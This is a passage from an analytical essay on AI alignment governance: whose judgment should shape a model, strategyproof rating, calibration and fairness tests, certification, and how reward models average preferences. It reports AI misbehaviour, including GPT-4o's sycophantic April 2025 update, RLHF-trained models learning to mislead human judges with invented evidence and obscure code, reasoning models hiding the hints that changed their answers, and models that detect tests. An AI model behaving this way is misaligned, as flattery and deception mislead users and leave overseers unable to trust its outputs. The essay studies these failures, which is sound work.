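People who help choose an AI's principles can't control how others will interpret them. If a patient asks about a frightening symptom and the principles call for both honesty and reassurance, someone has to decide which matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom to decide "alignment discretion" and measures it in two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. It compares annotators to judges who apply vague laws, except that nobody examines the annotators' rulings. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites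 findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the principles either conflict or don't favor one response. A developer can therefore give the public a say over the principles while leaving many hard cases to raters or another AI.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested public input on a chatbot's rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 US adults proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and math. The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. For Claude 3, released in 2024, the company added a principle from the experiment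 on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge responses to sensitive prompts, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't. In both projects, the public could raise objections, but the company decided which ones to act on.

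Better surveys might not be enough. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give sufficient grounds for thinking that a controversial answer is right, or that the developer had legitimate authority to choose it. This is a fair criticism of asking 1,000 people once and treating the result as the public's consent. But the developer will train the model on something, and a published rule at least gives critics a specific target.

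### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Written rules are also only one of several influences on training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI rewards a model for several things at once, including whether its answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weights given to these rewards shape the model's behavior, and the post describes what happened when OpenAI got them wrong.

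In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

The new model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. It did well on most of the automated tests, including behavioral ones. In an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's own specialists also talked with it in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. None flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before,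 but no test in its release process measured it.

When the numbers conflicted with the specialists' unease, OpenAI went with the numbers. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

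In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The company later said the launch was "the wrong call".

A thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user is good evidence that a reply pleased them, but OpenAI also let it influence how ChatGPT should treat people who are angry or in doubt. Users rate a reply before they know how its advice will turn out, and the people they are angry with can't rate it.

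The case is weaker evidence that experts should overrule users. The specialists had only a vague complaint, and if OpenAI delayed every update that felt slightly off, some of the delays would be mistakes. We also remember this complaint because it turned out to be right. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the A/B tests look good. This meant that specialists' comments on a model's behavior could now block its release.

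### When overseers exaggerate

So far the overseers have all been honest, but people who know their answers will shape a model may have a reason to misreport their views. Suppose five reviewers each say how cautious a medical chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Three of them want a 4 and two want a 7, and each likes the result less the further it is from their own number. If everyone is honest, the average is 5.2. If the two cautious reviewers answer 10 instead, the average rises to 6.4, much closer to the 7 they want. The other three can retaliate by answering 0, which brings it down to exactly 4. The developer then has three 0s and two 10s from people whose real preferences differ by only 3 points, and the cautious pair is worse off than if everyone had told the truth.

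Using the median, or middle answer, removes the temptation to exaggerate. The median is 4 whether the cautious pair answers 7 or 10. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves a related result for people who report a range instead of a single number. Only a median rule can treat everyone alike, never reward a false report and never pick a result when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, and it can do so only if the number of people is odd. The drawback is that a median ignores how strongly people feel, so the cautious pair could not raise the result even if they believed that a 4 would lead to deaths.

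People can mislead a reward model in the same way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, relabelled here in everyday terms. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about clarity. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on clarity. A system that learns each rater's values and maximizes their total will choose A, which scores 1 against 0.75 for B. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike clarity as much as the second likes it. Their reports on clarity cancel out, so only detail counts and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

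A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case destroy almost all the benefit of training. They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, so with ten raters it might deliver only a tenth. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce very bad results for everyone else.

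Their remedy gives up some of this guarantee. It estimates a range of plausible values for each rater separately, then takes the median across raters for each feature of a response, such as detail or clarity. It picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic of the resulting medians. A rater can still gain by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks as data accumulate, halving when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

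The method avoids the 1/k result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently. That is often unrealistic, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The method's results also approach the best achievable average only if, in a large group, the median rater's values are close to the average. Among the five reviewers, the median was 4 and the average was 5.2, and adding more people in the same proportions would not close the gap.

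Wojtowicz and colleagues look for fully strategyproof rules, setting aside the problem of estimating people's values. They assume that a person's values are a weighted sum of a response's features. Under one family of rules, people vote separately on each question, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. Only the side a person takes counts, so exaggerating has no effect. In the simplest version, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

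They used real people's choices in four areas to calculate how much less total benefit that version would produce than a rule that maximizes it. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems about whom a self-driving car should save. The chatbot figure comes from 2,387 annotators in the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. The loss tended to be larger where opinion was more evenly split. In theory the loss has no limit, because the rule can follow a majority that barely cares over a minority that cares a great deal. Other strategyproof rules might lose less.

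Ordinary RLHF is one of these honest rules under ideal conditions: raters always pick the response they favor, the training questions match those the model will face, and the model gives each response about as often as raters chose it. In the earlier example of 73 choices against 27, the model met the last condition when β was 1. If developers push the model harder toward high scores, they break that condition, and the guarantee no longer follows.

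Questions with checkable answers allow another solution. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study apps that ask drivers whether a road is congested and later compare their reports with data from road sensors. Drivers whose reports prove accurate get more weight in later rounds. Hao and Duan prove that this keeps self-interested drivers honest and that, over many rounds, the combined reports become on average nearly as accurate as those of the best driver, who can still be wrong. A median would keep making avoidable errors, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate driver. The method can't be applied to how cautious a chatbot should be, because there is no comparable measurement to check those judgments against.

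These results are mathematical and don't show how often raters try to steer a model. Most paid raters probably care more about finishing the task. The clearest evidence of strategic behavior that Hao and Duan cite concerns who qualifies as a rater. Many workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their experience, to get better-paid tasks. A developer that gives doctors' ratings extra weight should therefore check that those raters are doctors.

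### Standing by question

A developer could combine the four grounds by giving each group a fixed share of influence, such as 60% for doctors and 40% for patients. But doctors could then outvote patients on whether a reply is easy to understand, while patients would dilute the doctors' judgment on doses. It makes more sense to give people standing on the questions where their ground for it is strong. For a hospital's medical chatbot, the allocation might look like this:

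| Question | Whose judgment counts | Ground | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply medically correct? | Doctors | Knowledge | Check their credentials, and give more weight to those who prove right |
| Is it clear and respectful? | Patients who use the chatbot | Being affected | Don't treat their ratings as evidence of accuracy or safety |
| How much risk is acceptable, and for whom? | A public panel with extra seats for the patients most at risk | Representation and being affected | Fix the weights before anyone answers |
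| Is it legal? | Regulators and auditors | Legal authority | Publish the reasons and allow appeals |
| Which services should it offer within these limits? | The hospital and the developer | Contract | Publish the rules |

This also helps with weighing an auditor's single verdict against a rater's thousands of comparisons. The auditor and the rater are judging different things, so the developer doesn't need to put their judgments on the same scale. In the GPT-4o case, thumbs-up ratings would still have counted as evidence that replies were clear and pleasant, but not that encouraging someone's anger was wise.

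To make this work, the developer has to record who answered and ask more specific questions than "Which response is better?", which mixes several rows of the table. Freedman describes a system that keeps a separate reward model for each person and lets a chosen "jury" of these models vote on the AI's possible responses. In tests with simulated annotators, the choice of jury could change the outcome substantially. A developer could use a different jury for each question and, as people's values change, add new members without retraining the whole system.

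Someone has to draw up the table, and at present the developer does. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights concentrates power, but they don't say who should set them. The developer could at least publish the allocation before collecting any judgments. Outsiders could then object to it, and the developer couldn't change the weights after seeing the judgments without anyone noticing.

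Many conversations will involve several rows at once. Suppose a user tells the chatbot that they have stopped taking their medication and feel wonderful. Doctors should judge whether stopping is dangerous, and users should judge whether the reply is respectful. The panel should decide whether the chatbot should keep urging the user to see a doctor after the user has asked it to drop the subject.

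## Sorting reasons for trust into rewards, requirements and measurements

Once a developer has decided whose judgment counts on each question, it has to turn those people's reasons for trust into something that training can use. In the standard pipeline, a reward is a number attached to one response. A patient who reads one reply from a hospital's chatbot can see whether it contains an explanation, but not whether the chatbot is right 95% of the time, because reliability is a frequency over many replies. Judging fairness requires comparing outcomes between groups, so the patient also can't tell from one reply whether the chatbot misses more emergencies among women than among men. A certificate isn't in the reply either, because it is a fact about an institution and the process it followed. Raters who have to score one reply for reliability will probably score how reliable it sounds.

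A developer can still use all four reasons if it doesn't force them all into the reward. It can make a property a requirement, meaning a condition that the model must meet before release however well it scores. It can also keep something purely as a measurement, which it records but never trains on. For the hospital's chatbot, the sorting might look like this:

| Reason for trust | Reward | Requirement | Measurement only |
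|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Sources exist and support the claims; each step of a calculation follows | Explanations mention what changed the answer, in tests where the developer knows what did | Whether explanations make people more willing to rely on the chatbot |
| Reliability | Correct answers to checkable questions; honest statements of confidence | Error rate and calibration error below fixed limits on the hospital's own cases | How reliable people think it is |
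| Equal treatment | Same advice when only the patient's group changes | Gap in error rates between groups below a fixed limit | Whether the people affected consider it fair |
| Certificate | Nothing | Valid certificate from an independent body for this version and this use | Whether the certificate changes people's trust |

A requirement is stricter than a reward with a large weight. Suppose users approve of 82% of version A's replies and 78% of version B's, but the rates of missed emergencies for two groups differ by 8 percentage points under A and 2 under B. If the developer subtracts half a point of approval for each point of that gap, A scores higher, 78 to 77. If it subtracts a whole point, B scores higher, 76 to 74. A requirement that the gap stay below 3 points rules out A however many users approve of it. The developer still maximizes reward minus the penalty for drifting, but only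 among policies that meet the requirements. In practice, it can test each version and reject those that fail.

Outsiders should run some of these tests. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) notes that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that outsiders' limited access to those systems makes this easier.

### Reliability and equal treatment

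Developers can reward correctness one response at a time wherever a program or an expert can check the answer. Whether the model knows when it is likely to be wrong shows up only over many answers. The usual test sorts answers into groups by the confidence the model stated, then compares that confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 600 of them and gets 480 right, which is 80%. It states 60% confidence on the other 400 and gets 240 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. The developer also needs a limit on the error rate, because a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration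 error of zero.

Measuring calibration takes many responses, but a developer can still encourage it by rewarding each response separately. One way is to subtract the Brier score, (c − o)², from the reward for each answer, where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chatbot has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%, so stating the true chance earns more reward on average. Raters may instead encourage overconfidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues from earlier studies that raters often prefer a confident but slightly wrong response to a hedged and accurate one, so reward models learn to favor assertion over doubt.

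Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. If the chatbot makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 randomly chosen test cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but only for cases like those 300. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. The hospital therefore needs to test the chatbot on its own patients' questions.

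*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics and defines the common ones. Suppose the chatbot advises some patients to seek urgent care. Demographic parity compares how often it gives that advice to each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among patients who need urgent care, and predictive equality only among those who don't.

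These tests can conflict even when the chatbot makes no mistakes. If half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones need urgent care, a perfect chatbot sends 50% of one group and 20% of the other. It passes equal opportunity and predictive equality but fails demographic parity. For a medical chatbot, a gap in missed emergencies is therefore a better test:

gap = |P(missed | urgent, group A) − P(missed | urgent, group B)|

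The limit matters as much as the formula. Suppose the chatbot misses 10 of 100 urgent cases in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, so an urgent patient in group B is twice as likely to be missed. The gap is 10 percentage points, which just meets a standard that Luo and colleagues describe as widely accepted. Another common rule, which the law in some places applies to demographic parity, requires one group's rate of favorable outcomes to be at least 80% of the other's. If we count a caught emergency as a favorable outcome, the rates are 90% for group A and 80% for group B, and the chatbot passes easily with a ratio of 89%.

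Luo and colleagues also let 26 people without AI expertise make the choices that AI experts usually make for a credit-rating system. The participants wanted to protect more characteristics than the law does, chose different metrics for different characteristics and set limits that varied but were stricter than usual. Twenty-six people are too few to show what limit the public would choose, but the results suggest that engineers shouldn't choose it alone. The hospital's public panel should decide how much inequality in risk to accept.

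A developer can also reward a model directly for giving the same advice when only the patient's gender changes in the prompt. This reward would not reveal that a chatbot misunderstands one dialect more often than another, because speakers of different dialects also phrase their questions differently. The comparison between groups would detect this.

### Explanations and the reasoning behind an answer

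Raters can judge whether the reasoning in an explanation is sensible, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Rewarding the explanations raters like can therefore reward unfaithful ones.

Researchers can test this by planting a cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it:

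faithfulness = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so a rater who likes detail might well prefer them. Training that rewarded only correct answers made Claude's explanations more faithful at first, but faithfulness leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for the latest models.

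The developer knows where the planted hints are, so it could reward the model for mentioning them. The model might then learn to mention only the kinds of hints used in training. The requirement should therefore use kinds of hints that the developer has kept out of training.

An explanation can also lead people to trust or follow a system when they shouldn't. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) summarizes two earlier experiments. In one, by Dzindolet and colleagues, people came to distrust an automated system after seeing it make errors, but an explanation of why it might err raised their trust and reliance even when neither was warranted. In the other, by Ehrlich and colleagues, people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when they were given a good reason for it.

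Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI needs explanations and found no consensus and no trend over time. Opponents of requiring explanations point out that doctors prescribe acetaminophen without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it works. Defenders reply that a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to other patients, while an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can check for this problem without an explanation, by comparing the patient with the people in the training data. They add that a wrong answer can come with a seemingly rational explanation.

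I think the opponents are right about explanations as evidence of accuracy, because the hospital can test accuracy directly. But a patient may still need reasons in order to choose between treatments or challenge a decision, and an accuracy figure can't replace those reasons.

### What a certificate can establish

A certificate can't be used to reward responses. A response could earn that reward only by mentioning a certificate, and a model would learn to mention one whether or not it existed. The certificate also comes too late, because auditors examine a finished model, and further training produces a model they haven't examined. The test is whether the certificate is in date, comes from an issuer independent of the developer, and covers both this version of the model and this use of it.

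A certificate that meets these conditions may still cover the wrong thing. According to the security blog SimeonOnSecurity, the international standard ISO 42001 sets out how an organization should govern its development and use of AI. A company could meet it and still release a model that makes dangerous mistakes. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in favor of certification, argues that certifiers should verify results in real use instead. It points out that a test before release covers only a single moment, and that capable models can increasingly detect tests and change their behavior.

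In experiments with 203 German participants, *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that for risky uses, people trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for its development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, certifying the management system worked best. Who issued the certificate mattered most, and self-certification made almost no difference. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the experts interviewed for *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* wanted certifiers in medicine to assess the doctor and the AI working together.

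### Seals in experiments

For a trust cue to be useful in training, people's response to it should depend on whether the system is any good. Most experiments on trust seals can't test this because they use hypothetical AI systems.

In the first two experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), labels on fictional AI systems clearly raised people's trust and also raised their intention to use the AI. The participants, 128 in the first experiment and 232 in the second, were recruited largely through social media and imagined applying for a job at a company that uses AI to evaluate applications. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

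The third experiment is the best guide, because its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, they rated the competence and reliability of a labeled system at 5.06 on average, against 4.27 for the same system without a label. Their intention to use the system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. The label's effect was about the same for a system that sorts job applications as for one that recommends songs. An earlier survey by Scharowski et al. also found that labels raised trust in low-stakes and high-stakes uses, but more in the high-stakes ones.

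De Almeida's team also found that labels can hurt systems that lack them. Each person in the third experiment rated two systems, one of which never had a label. People whose other system was labeled rated the unlabeled one's competence and reliability at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labels. If certification is slow or expensive, a good system could lose trust because its developer is still waiting for a label. This result is less certain, though, because the order of the two systems was random. Half of the participants rated the unlabeled system before they reached the labeled one, so the label can't have affected that rating in the way the researchers propose.

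*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found weaker effects: seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI, so the issuer's reputation might not fully explain the rise. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that a foundation's expert panel had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission group, which may have given them an issuer they trusted.

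Seals can also backfire. In an experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical?* found that skepticism about website seals made people mistrust the provider more and feel less protected. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites earlier work on a "trust tipping point", above which a system is already trustworthy enough that a label adds no trust. If that holds for AI, labels have the most influence on trust in the least trustworthy systems.

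*Certified But Imperfect* (Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, 2026) varied how reliable an AI was and whether it had a certificate. In the online experiment, 644 people used the AI to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary, average trust before use was 3.53 for the certified systems and 3.19 for the others, and people were slightly less vigilant with a certified system (3.67 against 3.87). These effects faded after people had used the AI, and its reliability became the strongest influence on their trust. An unreliable AI disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment lowered their trust further. RC Trust (2026), the research center that includes some of the authors, says certificates raised users' expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee.

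The certificate also helped people follow correct advice more often, particularly with the unreliable AI, perhaps because they would otherwise have dismissed the AI completely. So a certificate can improve people's decisions even though their first reaction to it doesn't depend on the system's quality. But people corrected their initial trust by using the AI and seeing it fail. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never learn whether the answer was right, so trust based on a certificate could last much longer.

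Making a seal the target changes what people work on. The American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026) describes how online marketplace sellers shifted their effort after a redesign of a quality badge. Administrative measures gave sellers more control over whether they earned the badge, but strengthened buyers' trust only when the measures tracked what buyers experienced. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) warn of two common failures: the certified practice exists only on paper, or the program doesn't achieve its goals. A developer that trains a model to pass a certifier's test risks both, so the certifier should keep its test cases secret and change them regularly.

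### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Training on approval carries a similar risk. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human-style approval for two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

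Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. On the passages, they learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they learned to write harder-to-read programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The models were small by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But most raters are short of time too, and the GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that users' approval can mislead a developer even with far better models.

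Warning people about sycophancy may not solve the problem, because they can report less trust in an AI and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants spent eight turns discussing a real dilemma involving someone in their lives with an AI that tended to take their side. Some saw a warning that the AI was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the effects of sycophancy. Both warnings lowered trust, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation on every measure. They had limited effect on how far people followed the AI's advice, and they did not make people feel less understood or cared for.

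### Rewarding what someone can check

Suppose that in the earlier example of 73 choices against 27, the favored reply is confident but wrong and the other is hedged but right. The wrong reply scores 1 point higher, so the chatbot gives it 73% of the time with β = 1 and almost always with β = 0.1.

If a doctor can check the answer and the developer adds 2 points for a correct one, the right reply leads by 1 point and the percentages reverse. With a bonus of only half a point, the wrong reply would still lead by half a point, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot would give it 99.3% of the time. So a developer that pushes hard toward high scores can't treat correctness as a small correction to approval.

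If nobody can check the answer, the developer can't add the bonus. Leaving approval out of the reward would keep the chatbot at its starting rate of 50% wrong replies instead of 73%. In general, this suggests rewarding a property where someone can check it and, where nobody can, keeping overseers' trust as a held-out measurement, one not used in training. If trust then rises while accuracy on checkable questions stays flat, the developer has a warning that something other than accuracy is persuading people. The developer could learn very little from a rise in trust if it had trained the chatbot on trust.

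A developer can end up optimizing for a measurement without intending to. If it builds ten versions and releases the one people trust most, it has selected for persuasiveness, much as training on trust would have. The developer should use trust to look for problems and choose between versions on other grounds.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can be justified when people have good reason to believe that someone is using a system against their interests. If a hospital used its chatbot to discourage expensive appointments, patients would be right to distrust it even if every medical fact it gave were correct. A single trust rating can't distinguish that reason from dislike of the chatbot's tone. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticize such ratings for being detached from evidence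 of performance. In their study, 418 people in the UK evaluated 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions, which let the researchers separate what people had been led to expect from what they experienced.

An obvious objection to the rule is that much of what matters in a chatbot's behavior can't be checked, so a developer who rewarded only checkable properties would neglect it. RLHF exists partly for this reason. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that people can often recognize a good response even when nobody can write a formula for one. A chatbot trained only on medical facts might tell someone about a terminal illness accurately but brutally.

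This reply is right about some properties. If patients find a chatbot's answer clear and respectful, no further fact could prove them wrong, so their judgment belongs in the reward. The rule applies when approval is used as evidence of something else, such as when a patient's liking for an answer is taken as evidence that its advice is safe. Developers can reduce confusion between the two by asking patients "Is this answer respectful?" instead of "Do you trust this chatbot?"

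For other questions, such as whether months of conversation with a chatbot are good for a lonely person, a developer has only fallible judgments to go on. Training may have to use these judgments, with precautions such as checking whether raters agree with each other. *Expert Evaluation* cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections gave no figures for rater agreement.

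Another approach is to help the raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses one AI model to solve a problem and another to support or criticize the solution before an AI judge. One experiment trained only the critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of convincing the judge of the correct answer. Good arguments may therefore help human raters less than hoped.

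The hospital could also measure how well its patients' approval indicates that a reply is safe. It might pick 200 replies that patients liked and have doctors spend an hour checking each. If the doctors found serious errors in 2 of them, approval would be a tolerable guide to safety on questions of that kind. If they found serious errors in 40, the hospital should stop using approval as a guide to safety on those questions. But the extra hour might not reduce disagreement between doctors and patients on a question such as how hard to urge a reluctant patient to see a doctor.

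## What averaging does inside a standard reward model

Even if doctors and patients still disagree after checking the facts, the standard pipeline gives each response a single score. Under ideal conditions, that score ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, not by the average benefit people get from them. Voting theorists call this measure the Borda score.

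### Why fitted scores follow the Borda score

Suppose a prompt has several possible responses, raters compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited, and each response can be scored independently of the others. For two responses y and z, let p be the share of people who prefer y, and let q be the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the gap between the two responses' scores. The average penalty for this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). As y's score rises, the penalty changes at the rate q − p, so a slight increase in the score reduces the penalty when q is below p and adds to it when q is above p.

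But y has only one score, and that score affects its comparisons with every other response. When the total penalty is as low as possible, no small change to y's score can reduce it further, so the differences between q and p must cancel out:

Σ q(y, z) = Σ p(y, z), summed over all other responses z

Dividing the right side by the number of other responses gives y's Borda score. The fit matches y's average even though it can get individual comparisons wrong.

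The last step shows that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Counting each response as tied with itself adds one half to both sides. For a response with fitted score t, the left side is then the sum of the Bradley–Terry predictions, 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(z)))), over all responses z, including the response itself. That sum is the same function of t for every response and increases with t, so a response with more wins must have a higher fitted score.

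Halpern and colleagues give a similar proof and trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the ranking stays the same if the developer adds a small penalty on large scores, which is a common safeguard.

The "randomly drawn alternative" comes from the responses the developer collected, so beating a response counts for more if it appears in more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also reduce each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the rule to one that ranks responses by how many majority votes they win against the others.

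### A reply that wins without anyone's sign-off

In this invented example, a patient asks a hospital's chatbot whether to keep taking a new drug that makes them dizzy. Four possible replies give the same advice but support it differently. Reply A gives a fluent explanation, B reports the chatbot's tested error rate on such questions, C follows a certified protocol step by step, and D does a little of all three.

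Patients make up 45% of the overseers, clinicians 35% and auditors 20%. The table shows how much each reply benefits each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone in a group benefits equally from a given reply and always picks the reply that benefits them more. Overseers sign off on a reply only if it benefits them by at least 0.6.

| Reply | Patients (45%) | Clinicians (35%) | Auditors (20%) | Borda score | Fitted score |
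|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45% | −0.16 |
| B: tested error rate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 56.7% | 0.21 |
| C: certified protocol | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 31.7% | −0.59 |
| D: a bit of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.53 |

Clinicians and auditors (55%) prefer D to A, patients and auditors (65%) prefer D to B, and patients and clinicians (80%) prefer D to C. These average 66.7%, so D wins. But D gives every group only 0.5, so no group approves it. Each of the other replies would have won one group's approval.

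There is a good case for choosing D anyway. A majority prefers it to each alternative, and it leaves no group with less than 0.5, while A, B and C each leave some group with 0.3 or less. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule generally favors broad acceptability over intense support, so it tends to pick compromises and rank polarizing responses lower. The rule is also simple to use, since the developer only needs to know how often each response wins, not who the raters are or how strongly they feel. Each rater can contribute as little as one comparison.

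Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that the rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones. Whether D is a sensible compromise or a bland failure depends on the overseers' thresholds, which comparisons don't reveal. If the thresholds were 0.5 instead of 0.6, all three groups would approve D. Other ways of combining the same judgments would pick other replies.

The developer would see a clear winner and a reward model that agrees with 63% of the recorded choices. But the model agrees with 67% of the patients' choices, 67% of the clinicians', and only 50% of the auditors', which is no better than chance. A developer who recorded each rater's group could find this difference in minutes.

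Even without that record, the developer could notice that the fitted scores predict raters will prefer D to A 67% of the time, when they do so only 55% of the time. With unlimited data and scores that can take any value, neither sampling error nor a reward model that is too small can explain such a gap, so no single set of Bradley–Terry scores describes the raters. The developer still wouldn't know whether the raters belong to separate camps or choose in a way that the formula doesn't capture.

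The scores also reverse one majority preference. Although 55% of overseers prefer C to A, A scores higher because the scores average over all the alternatives, and A does better than C against B and D.

### Near-duplicate responses

Averaging over alternatives makes the result depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose there are only two replies, X and Y, and 60% of people prefer X. X scores 60% and Y scores 40%. The developer then adds Y′, a copy of Y with one clumsy sentence. Everyone prefers Y to Y′, and 60% prefer X to Y′. X still scores 60%, the average of 60% against Y and 60% against Y′. But Y now scores 70%, the average of 40% against X and 100% against Y′, so it ranks above X even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

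This example relies on everyone noticing the clumsy sentence. If people chose between Y and Y′ at random, Y would score only 45% and X would stay ahead. But indistinguishable copies can also change the winner. Suppose there are three replies, and 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X leads Y by 60% to 57.5%. If the developer adds an exact copy of Z, X stays at 60% but Y rises to 63.3%, because Y's 75% win rate against Z now counts twice.

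Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses tend to be near-copies of a few answers, rephrased, reordered or padded. The number of copies of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, not on what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and show the effect in trained reward models. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who weighted food, art and romance differently. They then trained neural networks on two sets of comparisons, one with extra near-duplicates and one without. The highest average reward went to descriptions about romance in the set without the extra near-duplicates and to descriptions about art in the set with them. Both datasets were fairly large, so the researchers don't think chance alone explains the change.

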